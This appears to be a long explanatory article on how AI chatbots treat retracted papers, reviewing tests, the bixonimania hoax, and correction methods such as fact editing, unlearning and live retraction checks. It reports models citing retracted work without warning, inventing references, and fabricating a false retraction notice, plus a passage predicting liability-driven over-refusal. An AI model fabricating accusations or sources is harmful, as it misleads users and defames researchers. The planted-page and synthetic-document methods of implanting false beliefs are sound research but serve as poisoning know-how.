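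Some findings are more favorable to regulation. Before Dodd-Frank, a company whose two main ratings fell on either side of the investment-grade line could buy a third, usually from Fitch, to break the tie. *The Game Changer* (2021) reports that companies did this less after the law. The study of government ratings concludes that regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. Dimitrov and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which ratings became more accurate and timely after a 2002 law on corporate fraud. However, *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after 2010 than similar unrated companies. Stricter ratings may have harmed borrowers who had done nothing wrong.

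### How AI companies compare

Chatbot developers don't usually earn their money from the scientists and newsrooms whose work their chatbots summarize. Where licensing deals exist, the developers pay them. This removes the worst incentive in the ratings business, although it would return if drug companies or publishers could pay for favorable treatment in answers. Charging users doesn't guarantee accuracy. Investors who already own a bond don't want to see it downgraded, and Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes an industry remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Chatbot users may similarly prefer an answer that agrees with them.

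Several large AI companies compete for users. In how they are paid, they are closer to stock analysts than to Fitch, because their users are their customers, so Fitch's rise doesn't suggest that competition will make their answers worse. How quickly users discover a bad answer depends on the question. Someone who asks for code soon finds out whether it runs, while someone who asks about soy labels may never learn that a journal retracted the study. Competition should therefore improve chatbots mainly where users can check the answers.

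Bond defaults are public, and anyone can look up who rated the bond, while a chatbot's errors mostly stay in private conversations. But researchers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in a day and check its answers against known facts, whereas it takes years to learn whether a rating was right.

Readers also need to know where an error entered. Sumner and colleagues had to compare the journal article, the press release and the news story to show that newspapers had often copied their exaggerations from press releases. Readers can make the same comparison if a model's answer has accurate links, but not if the answer comes from the model's weights. The AI company might then take the blame for a scientist's overstatement, or blame a scientist for its own.

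Liability could push AI companies toward the same defensive behavior as the rating agencies. If a company had to pay damages for harmful medical answers but not for useless ones, it could refuse more questions or tell everyone to see a doctor. Users would then learn to ignore that advice, even when it mattered. This is a prediction based on the ratings evidence. A rule that also rewarded useful answers might avoid the problem.

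The analogy is weakest on bargaining power. The agencies could defeat a law by withholding their consent because SEC rules had made ratings part of the sale. Chatbots are not a required part of most medical or scientific work, and if a developer stopped its chatbot from answering health questions, patients could still read the guidelines. A developer would gain some of the agencies' power if hospitals or regulators began to require its model's answers.

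## Controlled tests of how models treat retracted papers

ChatGPT's answers about the soy and TIGIT papers are only two cases. Several research groups have tested models on much larger sets of papers whose retraction status the groups already knew. The results depend heavily on what the model is asked. A model that doesn't mention a retraction when it grades or summarizes a paper may still report it when a user asks about it directly.

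### When nobody asks about retraction

In September 2024, Thelwall and four colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had drawn unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism. The team asked the model to grade each paper's quality using the guidelines of Britain's national research assessment. They repeated the request 30 times per paper because a model's grades vary between runs.

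None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The model's October 2023 training cut-off explains little of this, because serious concerns about all but eight of the papers had been raised by then.

A person grading an abstract without looking anything up might also miss many of these retractions. The request also didn't include anything about retraction, so the test can't distinguish a model that has no record of the problem from one that has a record but doesn't mention it. Either way, the user doesn't learn that the journal has withdrawn the paper, which someone asking how good it is would want to know.

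The team then took 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were positive, meaning the model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. It called the claim false in only 1% of answers and unsupported or not established in another 22%. Five claims received both a positive answer and a denial in different runs, so two users could have come away with opposite impressions.

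A positive answer can be correct, because a retraction removes only one paper's support for a claim and other research may still support it. Thelwall's team left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, so the soy paper would not have qualified. But at least one claim, that a species named *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, was plainly false. The species was based on a single forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on prominent health disputes. They cast doubt on five claims in all ten runs, and three of those claims were about Covid-19.

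Gu and colleagues ran a smaller test, asking GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to beSpacific, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

### Questions whose answer is a retracted paper

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, used questions that were much more likely to bring up a retracted paper. They collected 93 retracted research articles about stem cells and turned each one's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?" They put each question once to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 (from Elon Musk's xAI) and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek).

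| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Of these, answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

One sentence in the article gives 53 for Grok 3 instead of 69, but 53 can't be right, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT had 59 of these papers in common.

The retracted paper was the correct answer to each question, so a model that named it had done what the user asked. The failure was naming it without a warning, which ChatGPT did 28 times (30% of all questions) and Grok 3 did 37 times (40%). When ChatGPT did mention a retraction, it also explained the reason and advised caution. These rates can't be applied to people who ask open questions about stem-cell treatments, because they haven't steered the model toward a retracted paper.

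DeepSeek returned only one retracted paper, but its result was the worst of the three because it usually invented a study with a plausible title. In later answers it added authors, a journal and a year. Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years. DeepSeek invented publication details for all 20, while Grok 3 gave the correct title for 16. DeepSeek's low count of retracted papers therefore reflects a failure to find real papers of any kind rather than caution. None of the three models described a sound paper as retracted.

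*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a later article about AI systems that automate research, reports that the three models "used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles". That number is correct only as a count of papers that at least one model used. One model used 74 and another used 69, with 59 in common. The summary omits that ChatGPT warned about most of the papers it used and that DeepSeek used almost none.

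### Asking a model directly, without a web search

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, took 161 papers from the earlier set, all retracted before October 2023, and asked three models whether each had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, all of which anyone can download and run. They had no internet access in this test, so their answers had to come from their weights or the prompt. Their training data ran to at least nine months after the latest retraction.

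The 161 papers were some of the most publicized retractions in science. GPT OSS identified 29 of them as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%).

The models tended to recognize the same retractions. All three identified 14 of them, compared with an average of about 0.5 expected if each model had guessed independently at its own rate. All three missed 125, so a user who consulted all three and believed any "yes" would have found only 36 retractions, or 22%. It was therefore little reassurance of a paper's soundness that none of the models identified it as retracted.

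Even the correct answers often came with wrong explanations. Gemma correctly described a superconductivity paper as retracted but gave data fabrication as one reason. The journal's notice cited inaccurate descriptions of the paper's materials, measurements and data processing, and questions others had raised about its electrical data. Fabrication is a much more serious charge against a named scientist than anything in the passages Thelwall quotes.

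The prompt's wording may have lowered the detection rates. It told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction. They may have searched the abstract for a label without using what they had learned in training. But Thelwall chose famous cases to give the models their best chance, and there is little reason to expect higher rates for obscure papers.

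He also ran 34,070 sound papers from eight journals through the same models. Given titles and abstracts, the three models together falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06%. With the full text the rate was 0.11%, although in nearly half of those runs the model gave no answer or ignored the required format.

Even a rare false alarm can do damage. A model fabricated an entire retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, writing in the name of another journal's editor. The notice falsely alleged copied text, identical equations and physically untenable results, and falsely cited three earlier papers as the sources of the copying.

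To test whether the models' false alarms reflected real mistakes, Thelwall asked them whether each paper contained "clear errors" in its methods. Gemma answered yes for more than 96% of the papers in every journal, and GPT OSS for more than 90% in five of the eight. Thelwall checked 30 papers manually and found the alleged error plausible in only two. These models would have given critics little help in finding careless work, because they flagged nearly every paper.

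### What the rates mean for 10,000 papers

Sound papers far outnumber retracted ones, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.06% can produce more wrong flags than a detection rate of 18% produces correct ones. Suppose someone asks a model about 10,000 papers, 20 of which have been retracted. At those rates, the model would detect about 4 of the 20 retracted papers and wrongly flag about 6 of the other 9,980.

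| | Model answers "retracted" | Model answers "not retracted" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 retracted papers | about 4 | about 16 |
| 9,980 sound papers | about 6 | about 9,974 |

Only about four of the ten flagged papers are retracted. Users also gain little reassurance when the model clears a paper. They knew before asking that 1 paper in 500 was retracted, and among the papers the model clears, the share is still about 1 in 610. The model is right 99.78% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answers "not retracted", which is right 99.8% of the time.

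The 20 retractions are an assumption. The 18% is GPT OSS's result on famous papers, and the 0.06% is the pooled rate for all three models, so the example shows how the rates combine but doesn't predict how any one product would perform.

Other chatbots have raised many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked them to identify the retracted papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that remain valid, and the other 32 were by other researchers with the same surname and first initial.

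On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other Boldts. If that 4.5% rate held for the 10,000 papers, a chatbot would flag about 450 sound papers along with at most ten retracted ones.

This finding probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary list of references, where few authors share a name with a notorious one. Thelwall's prompts left out the authors' names, while Metze's references included them, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies. The chatbots seem to have associated the name "Boldt, J." with retraction and treated every paper under it as suspect. A cautious reader might also suspect Boldt's own valid papers, but the suspicion is unjust to the other researchers who share his name, and they would have trouble discovering it.

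Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, using the original prompt and a shorter one. Some chatbots now described papers as "worth double-checking" or as likely to be among the retracted ones. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It could help a person willing to look up a short list of doubtful papers, but not someone who had asked the chatbot in order to avoid looking them up.

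### Free chatbots and research tools

Chatbots used through their websites often draw on a web search to answer, which the offline models could not do. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots or AI search engines, and three were products marketed to researchers for finding and summarizing papers.

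The team chose 15 retracted papers: the ten that other scientists had cited most, including Wakefield's vaccine paper, and five that journals had retracted shortly before the test. They asked five questions about each paper, all in the same chat:

1. Give an overview of publications on these keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarize this paper.
4. Is this paper retracted?
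5. Why is this paper retracted?

The tool passed the overview questions if it left out the retracted paper or included it with a warning. A paper counted as fully correct only if the tool answered all five questions correctly. The team asked each question twice and counted how often the second answer received a different mark.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Marks that changed on repetition (of 75) |
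|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace (research tool) | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS (research tool) | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus (research tool) | 0 | 6 | 19 |

Fifteen papers are too few to rank the chatbots. ChatGPT 5's eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

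The all-or-nothing standard also makes the tools look less accurate than their individual answers were. ChatGPT 5 got all five answers right for only 53% of papers, but a tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time would get the same result if its mistakes were independent. Tools also got no credit for calling a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without using the word "retracted". This strict marking is reasonable if the tool is supposed to replace a database lookup, but a careful reader would have taken either phrase as a warning.

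In other ways the test was lenient. The fifth question reveals that the paper is retracted. Every paper in the main test was retracted, so a tool that always answered "yes" to the fourth question would have had a perfect score on it. Labenbacher and colleagues later added some sound papers for comparison, but asked the tools only the two overview questions about them, so the study doesn't measure how often these tools raise false alarms. A tool could also pass the overview questions by failing to find the paper. In the comparison, tools found the sound papers in up to 90% of cases, though the team used newer versions of the tools.

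The research tools' scores of zero are the most surprising result. SciSpace passed the overview questions for seven papers, and ScienceOS and Consensus each passed them for nine, so they must have failed on those papers when asked to summarize the paper or report its status. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools search their own stored collections, which their makers don't regularly update from sources that record retractions. Another possibility is that the makers built the tools to answer scientific questions and never equipped them to report a particular paper's status. In either case, the fact that a tool was made for scientists didn't indicate that it checked for retractions.

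The team tested a tenth tool, OpenEvidence, separately because it covers only health care and is open only to health professionals. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers, a worrying combination in a product for doctors.

ChatGPT 5 was the newest commercial model in any of these tests, and the companies have since replaced it several times. Paid versions in 2025 may already have done better. The results don't form a trend that could be projected to late 2026, because each group asked different questions about different papers. GPT-4o-mini gave no unprompted warnings in 2024 and GPT-4o gave dozens of warnings a few months later, but GPT-4o-mini was grading abstracts and GPT-4o was identifying studies.

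### Labels that the model can see

Two accidents in Thelwall's studies suggest that models handle retractions much better when their input includes the warning. In the 2024 test, the team mistakenly pasted two papers' retraction notices in place of their abstracts. GPT-4o-mini gave the papers average grades of 1.01 and 1.13, near the bottom of the scale. It may have responded to the notices, or only to the lack of research to grade.

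The 2026 study also accidentally included, among its supposedly sound papers, three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The offline models recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases when given the full text, but missed more than four-fifths of famous retractions when relying on memory.

In these nine answers, a small sample, the publisher's label and the software around the model seemed to matter more than the model's knowledge. The results also support NISO's request that publishers put the word "retracted" at the start of the title. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers check cited papers against Crossref or PubMed before an answer reaches the user, since they see no practical way to remove a retracted finding from a trained model.

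### A disease that did not exist

A plain warning in a document doesn't always work. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where chatbots get their information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts the experiment, partly from a report in *Nature*. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers put online without peer review) that described sore eyes and discolored eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

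The preprints contained jokes that should have alerted any reader, some of which Osmanovic Thunström listed in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up.

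By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the fake disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, which made them leading, because a chatbot may treat any invented word as real. Asking about a second fake disease that the team had never posted anywhere would have shown how much of the effect came from the planted pages.

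Questions that only described symptoms are better evidence, because they didn't give the chatbot the disease's name. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. Few real patients would have done the same. Neither magazine reports how many questions the team asked or how often the disease came up, so the experiment shows that claims from a handful of fake pages can appear in medical answers but doesn't measure the risk.

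Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. But a live web search probably supplied at least some of the earliest answers, because they came within months of the first posts, and companies usually take longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. The preprint server has since taken both papers down, which keeps a search from returning them there but doesn't affect a model that has already trained on them.

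People made the same mistake. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, cited the fictitious disease. *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, published the article in November 2024 and retracted it sixteen months later. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references in the article, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and states that the editors had lost confidence in the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the decision.

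According to Osmanovic Thunström, the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, because a peer-reviewed article now mentioned it. She gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible for any system that ranks journal articles above blog posts. Checking retraction databases would not have revealed the problem for sixteen months, because the *Cureus* article had not yet been retracted.

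Bixonimania has since become famous as a hoax, and a chatbot that searches for it now will find many pages that say so.

### Scoring how a model handles retractions

Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score, which developers and evaluators could calculate automatically from the Retraction Watch and Crossref data:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim).

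If an answer supports its claims with 20 citations, and one is a retracted paper presented as sound, the score is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. A retracted paper doesn't count against the model if the answer warns about it or discusses it only as history. The total excludes citations that don't support any claim, so a model can't raise its score by adding irrelevant references. If an answer has no supporting citations, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0.

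Retractions are rare, so a model can score well on this test without checking anything. If 2 papers in every 1,000 are retracted, a system that cites at random will score about 0.998, and one that checks every paper perfectly will score 1.000, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Chauhan acknowledges this, and argues that the score becomes informative on disputed or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers are concentrated. If journals had retracted 30% of the papers relevant to a set of test questions, a system that ignored retractions would score about 0.7, and a score of 0.95 would show that a system was catching most of them.

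The stem-cell results expose another weakness in the score, which choosing harder questions doesn't fix. If each answer in that study had one supporting citation, ChatGPT would score about 0.70, Grok 3 about 0.60 and DeepSeek about 0.99. DeepSeek would score highest because invented papers never appear in a retraction database. An answer with no citations gets a perfect 1, although its reader has nothing to check. The score is therefore only useful alongside a test of whether the cited papers exist and support what the answer says.

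The score also weights every citation equally. An answer could base its main medical advice on one retracted trial, cite 49 sound references on minor points, and score 0.98. An answer that cited a systematic review whose conclusion depended on retracted trials would get full marks, as long as no journal had retracted the review itself.

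## Experiments on putting a correction into a model

When a journal retracts a paper, the publisher can relabel it on its website the same day. A language model has no such page, so its developer can instead train a new model on cleaner text, edit the stored fact, train the model to stop producing the claim (unlearning), or leave the weights alone and have the system look up each paper's status when a user asks a question. Researchers have tested parts of all four approaches, mostly on small models and mostly with facts other than retracted findings.

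### Why a notice doesn't undo a learned claim

During training, every passage that repeats a claim shifts the weights slightly toward reproducing it. A well-known finding reaches the model through the original paper, later papers that cite it, textbooks and news stories, all in different words. If the finding is retracted, the retraction notice is usually one short text, and it may not restate the finding. Training on the notice makes the model more likely to reproduce the notice, but it doesn't reverse the earlier changes, because training keeps no record of which passage caused which change.

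The notice is also at a disadvantage when it conflicts with the paper. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models trained on conflicting claims favor the one that appears more often or whose source looks more trustworthy. A journal article's claims usually appear more often than its retraction notice and come from a source that looks more trustworthy.

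Training text often contains a retracted paper but no mention of its retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. Among health and biology papers, the share was nearly half. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, the collection contained no mention of the retraction.

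Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. An AI model did almost all the reading and classification. The count of papers is fairly reliable, since 145 of the 150 matches checked were correct, but the 79% figure depends more on the AI model's reading.

Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about passages of European Union law that the EU had officially corrected, without giving them any documents. More than half of the answers matched neither the original nor the corrected text. When an answer did match one of them, it matched the erroneous original 45% of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. For example, all five models repeated the original text's error that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory. The corrected text makes the test mandatory.

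These errors may not come from the datasets Gracia searched. A model trained on a legal collection full of uncorrected text was no more likely to prefer the incorrect wording than its base model was. The datasets show that corrections are lost before training, but not how much this contributes to any particular wrong answer.

### Retraining on cleaned or labelled text

A developer could delete retracted papers before training its next model. Matching titles or DOIs against a retraction database would find most of them. Deletion wouldn't remove the later papers that repeat their findings. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Deletion also doesn't correct models already in use, and the new model couldn't tell a user who asks about a famous fraudulent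 paper that it was fraudulent.

Keeping the papers and labelling them as retracted would avoid the last problem, but a label in the training text may have little effect. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on about 40,000 invented documents supporting one false claim, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also identified which parts were false.

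These warnings made the model less likely to repeat absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but made little or no difference for plausible ones. The model could read the warnings and, when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, identified them as false. But training on the documents still changed its later answers.

Most retracted findings are plausible, so this result is discouraging for labels. However, it comes from further training a finished model on a huge number of documents about one claim. A single labelled paper among millions, present from the start of training, might have a different effect.

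Labels work much better when the model sees them as it answers. Gracia showed the five models the original and corrected legal passages side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage included its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gives the answer, but the result suggests that the models mainly lacked information about which version was current.

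Slocum and colleagues' method could in principle put a correction into a model by training it on thousands of varied documents that report the retraction. In their tests, plausible claims added this way affected related answers and usually survived challenges from a second model. But the researchers added one claim at a time. The Retraction Watch database has well over 50,000 entries, according to Chauhan. If each needed 40,000 documents, a developer would have to generate two billion. Fewer might be enough, but nobody in these experiments tried to add corrections on that scale.

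### Editing one fact at a time

Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change single facts in a trained model. Meng and colleagues published an influential early method, ROME, in 2022. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME as a method that first locates a fact in the model and then edits it.

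Inside one layer of the network, a table of weights, W, turns a list of numbers representing the subject, k, into another list, v, that helps determine the answer. To change the answer, the editor works out a new list, v*, that leads to the desired words, and then looks for a small change to the weights, Δ, such that

(W + Δ)k = v*.

This equation covers only the edited fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that follow from an edit. In its example, if the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and his country of residence may change too. Moving Rome to France would change many more facts, including the location of the Colosseum.

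Editing methods often fail to update the facts that an edit implies (its ripple effects). *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that direct edits typically succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the implied facts changed correctly less than about half the time, even on the simplest task. It also found that an edit spreads to facts stored in similar parts of the network, whether or not they are logically related, so it can reach an unrelated or contradictory fact and miss one that follows from the edit. In *SUIT* (2025), three newer methods all scored zero on one type of two-step question after 100 edits.

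Methods had improved by 2026, but a large gap remained. Huang and colleagues made 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, a small model, and measured whether the edited fact changed, whether implied facts changed with it, and whether other facts about the same subject stayed the same.

| Method | Edited fact correct | Implied facts correct | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 37.3% | 36.1% |
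| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 96.2% | 58.2% | 72.4% |

AlphaEdit restricts each edit so that it should leave a chosen set of other facts unchanged. Huang and colleagues' own method plans an edit together with the facts it implies, and cancels the edit if the plan looks likely to fail.

Repeated edits can also damage a model. In another test, ROME's success rate on Llama 3 was under 2% after 2,000 edits. Huang and colleagues' method and AlphaEdit both stayed above 94%, but 2,000 edits would cover only a small fraction of all retractions.

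A retraction is awkward to express as an edit. Editing replaces one answer with another, such as a player's old team with the new one, but a retraction often supplies no new answer. The notice for the soy-label paper didn't establish that labels have no effect on taste, so a developer would have nothing to replace the finding with. The developer could instead change the paper's status from "published" to "retracted". The model would then have to treat everything that rests on the paper differently, and editing methods are worst at making such implied changes.

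### Unlearning retracted claims

In unlearning, the developer trains the model to make certain answers less likely while keeping everything else intact, and no replacement fact is needed. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests whether this works for scientific claims. One part uses 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The papers come from Dolma, a public collection used to train the OLMo models, so OLMo was very probably trained on them.

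An AI model extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and questions about whether one statement explains another. Paul and colleagues kept questions that OLMo could already answer and split them into two sets that cover the same claims in different ways. If training on the first set removes a claim, OLMo should also fail the questions about that claim in the second set, which it never saw during unlearning.

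The training minimizes a sum of two losses. The forget loss is log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer it should forget. The retain loss is −log p for answers it should keep, multiplied by a weight, λ, that sets how much keeping them matters:

total = log p(forget) − λ × log p(retain).

Suppose λ is 1 and the model starts with a probability of 0.9 for each answer, so the total is 0. If the forget answer drops to 0.1 and the retain answer stays at 0.9, the total falls to about −2.2, which is the desired result. If the retain answer also drops, to 0.5, the total falls only to about −1.6. The second term therefore penalizes erasing everything at once.

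The simplest method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights directly to lower this total. But log p has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the answer's probability long after it has become unlikely. Negative preference optimization compares the current model with the original and changes the weights less as the two diverge. Paul and colleagues ran it with and without a retain loss; the results below are from the runs with one.

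The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after training on the first question set. The fourth column covers claims the model should keep, taken from other papers that the retracted ones cite. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | First set (trained) | Second set (same claims) | Claims to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before unlearning | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
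| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimization | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference roughly halved OLMo's score on the questions used in training, but its score on other questions about the same claims fell by only about six points. A developer who tested the model with the training questions would think it had forgotten much of the material, but a user who phrased the question differently would usually still get the retracted claim.

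Paul and colleagues call this suppression of surface patterns. If the claim had been removed, no wording would bring it back. Their loss measurements also suggest suppression. They calculated how much the loss on each correct answer rose after gradient difference, where a higher loss means a less probable answer. For the retracted papers, it rose by 3.53 on the trained questions and by 0.15 on the paired ones. On the benchmark's computer science papers, OLMo got 68 of 101 trained true-or-false questions wrong after unlearning, and none of the 101 paired ones.

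Llama's result with negative preference optimization looks more like removal, since scores on both sets fell sharply. But the model also lost about a fifth of its score on general knowledge and on the claims it was supposed to keep. Its 12.8% is also suspiciously low, because guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones right. The model could still answer questions, as it scored about 80% on background facts from the same retracted papers. It may have learned to avoid the correct answers without losing the information.

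A model that avoids its old answer about a retracted finding could make a new error. Many of the unlearned models' mistakes on computer science papers were answers of "false" where they had previously answered "true". A user would take "false" to mean that the opposite holds, but a retraction usually means only that the paper no longer supports the claim.

Unlearning one set of questions sometimes affected another. When Paul and colleagues trained OLMo on the second set with gradient difference, its score on the first set also fell, from 87.9 to 54.9, and its score on the claims it was meant to keep fell from 87.3 to 68.3. In these results, unlearning that spread to new wordings also tended to damage other knowledge.

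Heavily cited papers may be the hardest for a model to unlearn. In the computer science set, forgetting spread to the paired questions mainly for papers with fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that a highly cited finding appears in so many other texts that the model stores it in many overlapping ways. If the same is true of retracted papers, unlearning would work worst for the ones that influenced the most people.

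The experiments used only 91 retracted papers and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The article is inconsistent about whether training on the retracted papers changed all of a model's weights or only a small added set, which could affect how much the model forgot. Larger models might behave differently, but a developer would need evidence of that before telling a journal that it had removed a claim.

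### Checking a paper's status when the user asks

Thelwall found that offline models missed more than 80% of famous retractions. Labels in the input work well, however, so the most practical repair is to leave the model's weights unchanged. A search system can fetch papers, look up each one's DOI in a retraction database, and drop or mark the retracted ones before the model writes its answer. It can run the same check on every reference in the finished answer.

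Marking a paper as retracted seems safer than removing it from the search results. If the search system silently removes the paper, the model may still repeat the finding from its weights, and nothing in its input will contradict the finding. If the paper is marked, the model can tell the user about the retraction.

The data for such a check exist. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample, all retracted at least two years earlier. A literature tool that reads this flag would miss few older retractions, though recent ones could take time to appear. But the research tools in Labenbacher and colleagues' test did poorly, which suggests that tools may not use the data available to them. Chauhan points out that a system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the retraction status is missing from its input, so the flag has to reach the part of the software that writes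 the answer.

A live check can also fail because the search returned an outdated copy. Many systems store the text of papers in advance, and a copy saved before the paper was retracted doesn't include the retraction notice. A status saved with that copy is also out of date, so the system has to look up the status again for each question or refresh it often.

The same research may also have more than one identifier. A preprint normally has its own DOI, so looking up the preprint of a retracted article can miss the retraction unless the database links the two. About 3% of Gracia's matches were another publication of the same work. Matching titles and authors as well as DOIs would catch some of these, but could flag the wrong paper.

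Search methods make the notice hard to find because they rank documents by how closely they resemble the question. A question about whether a treatment works resembles the paper's abstract more than an administrative notice from the publisher. Chauhan makes a related point about studies that found no effect, which are often worded differently from a question framed around a positive result.

The hardest case is a review that looks sound but repeats a retracted finding. The review has its own DOI and no journal has retracted it, so a status check correctly shows no problem. Many papers could present this difficulty. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, examined 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023 and found that 2.1%, or about 220,000, cited a retracted paper.

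A tool that treated all of these as suspect would be a crude filter, because journals later retracted only 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. To determine whether a review's conclusion depends on the retracted work, the software would have to read the review and follow its argument, much as Xu and colleagues' volunteers did for clinical trials.

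### One misleading document among the search results

Newer research agents can do some of this reading. An agent is a model that runs its own searches and uses the results to choose what to look up next. In principle, it could trace a claim in a review to a trial and find that the journal had retracted the trial. *DRNoise* (2026) tests whether agents check claims this way when an easier answer is available.

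The benchmark has 100 tasks based on invented business records. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components. The test then adds a single article from a trade publication that names a different company, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both conditions. All the original records remain available.

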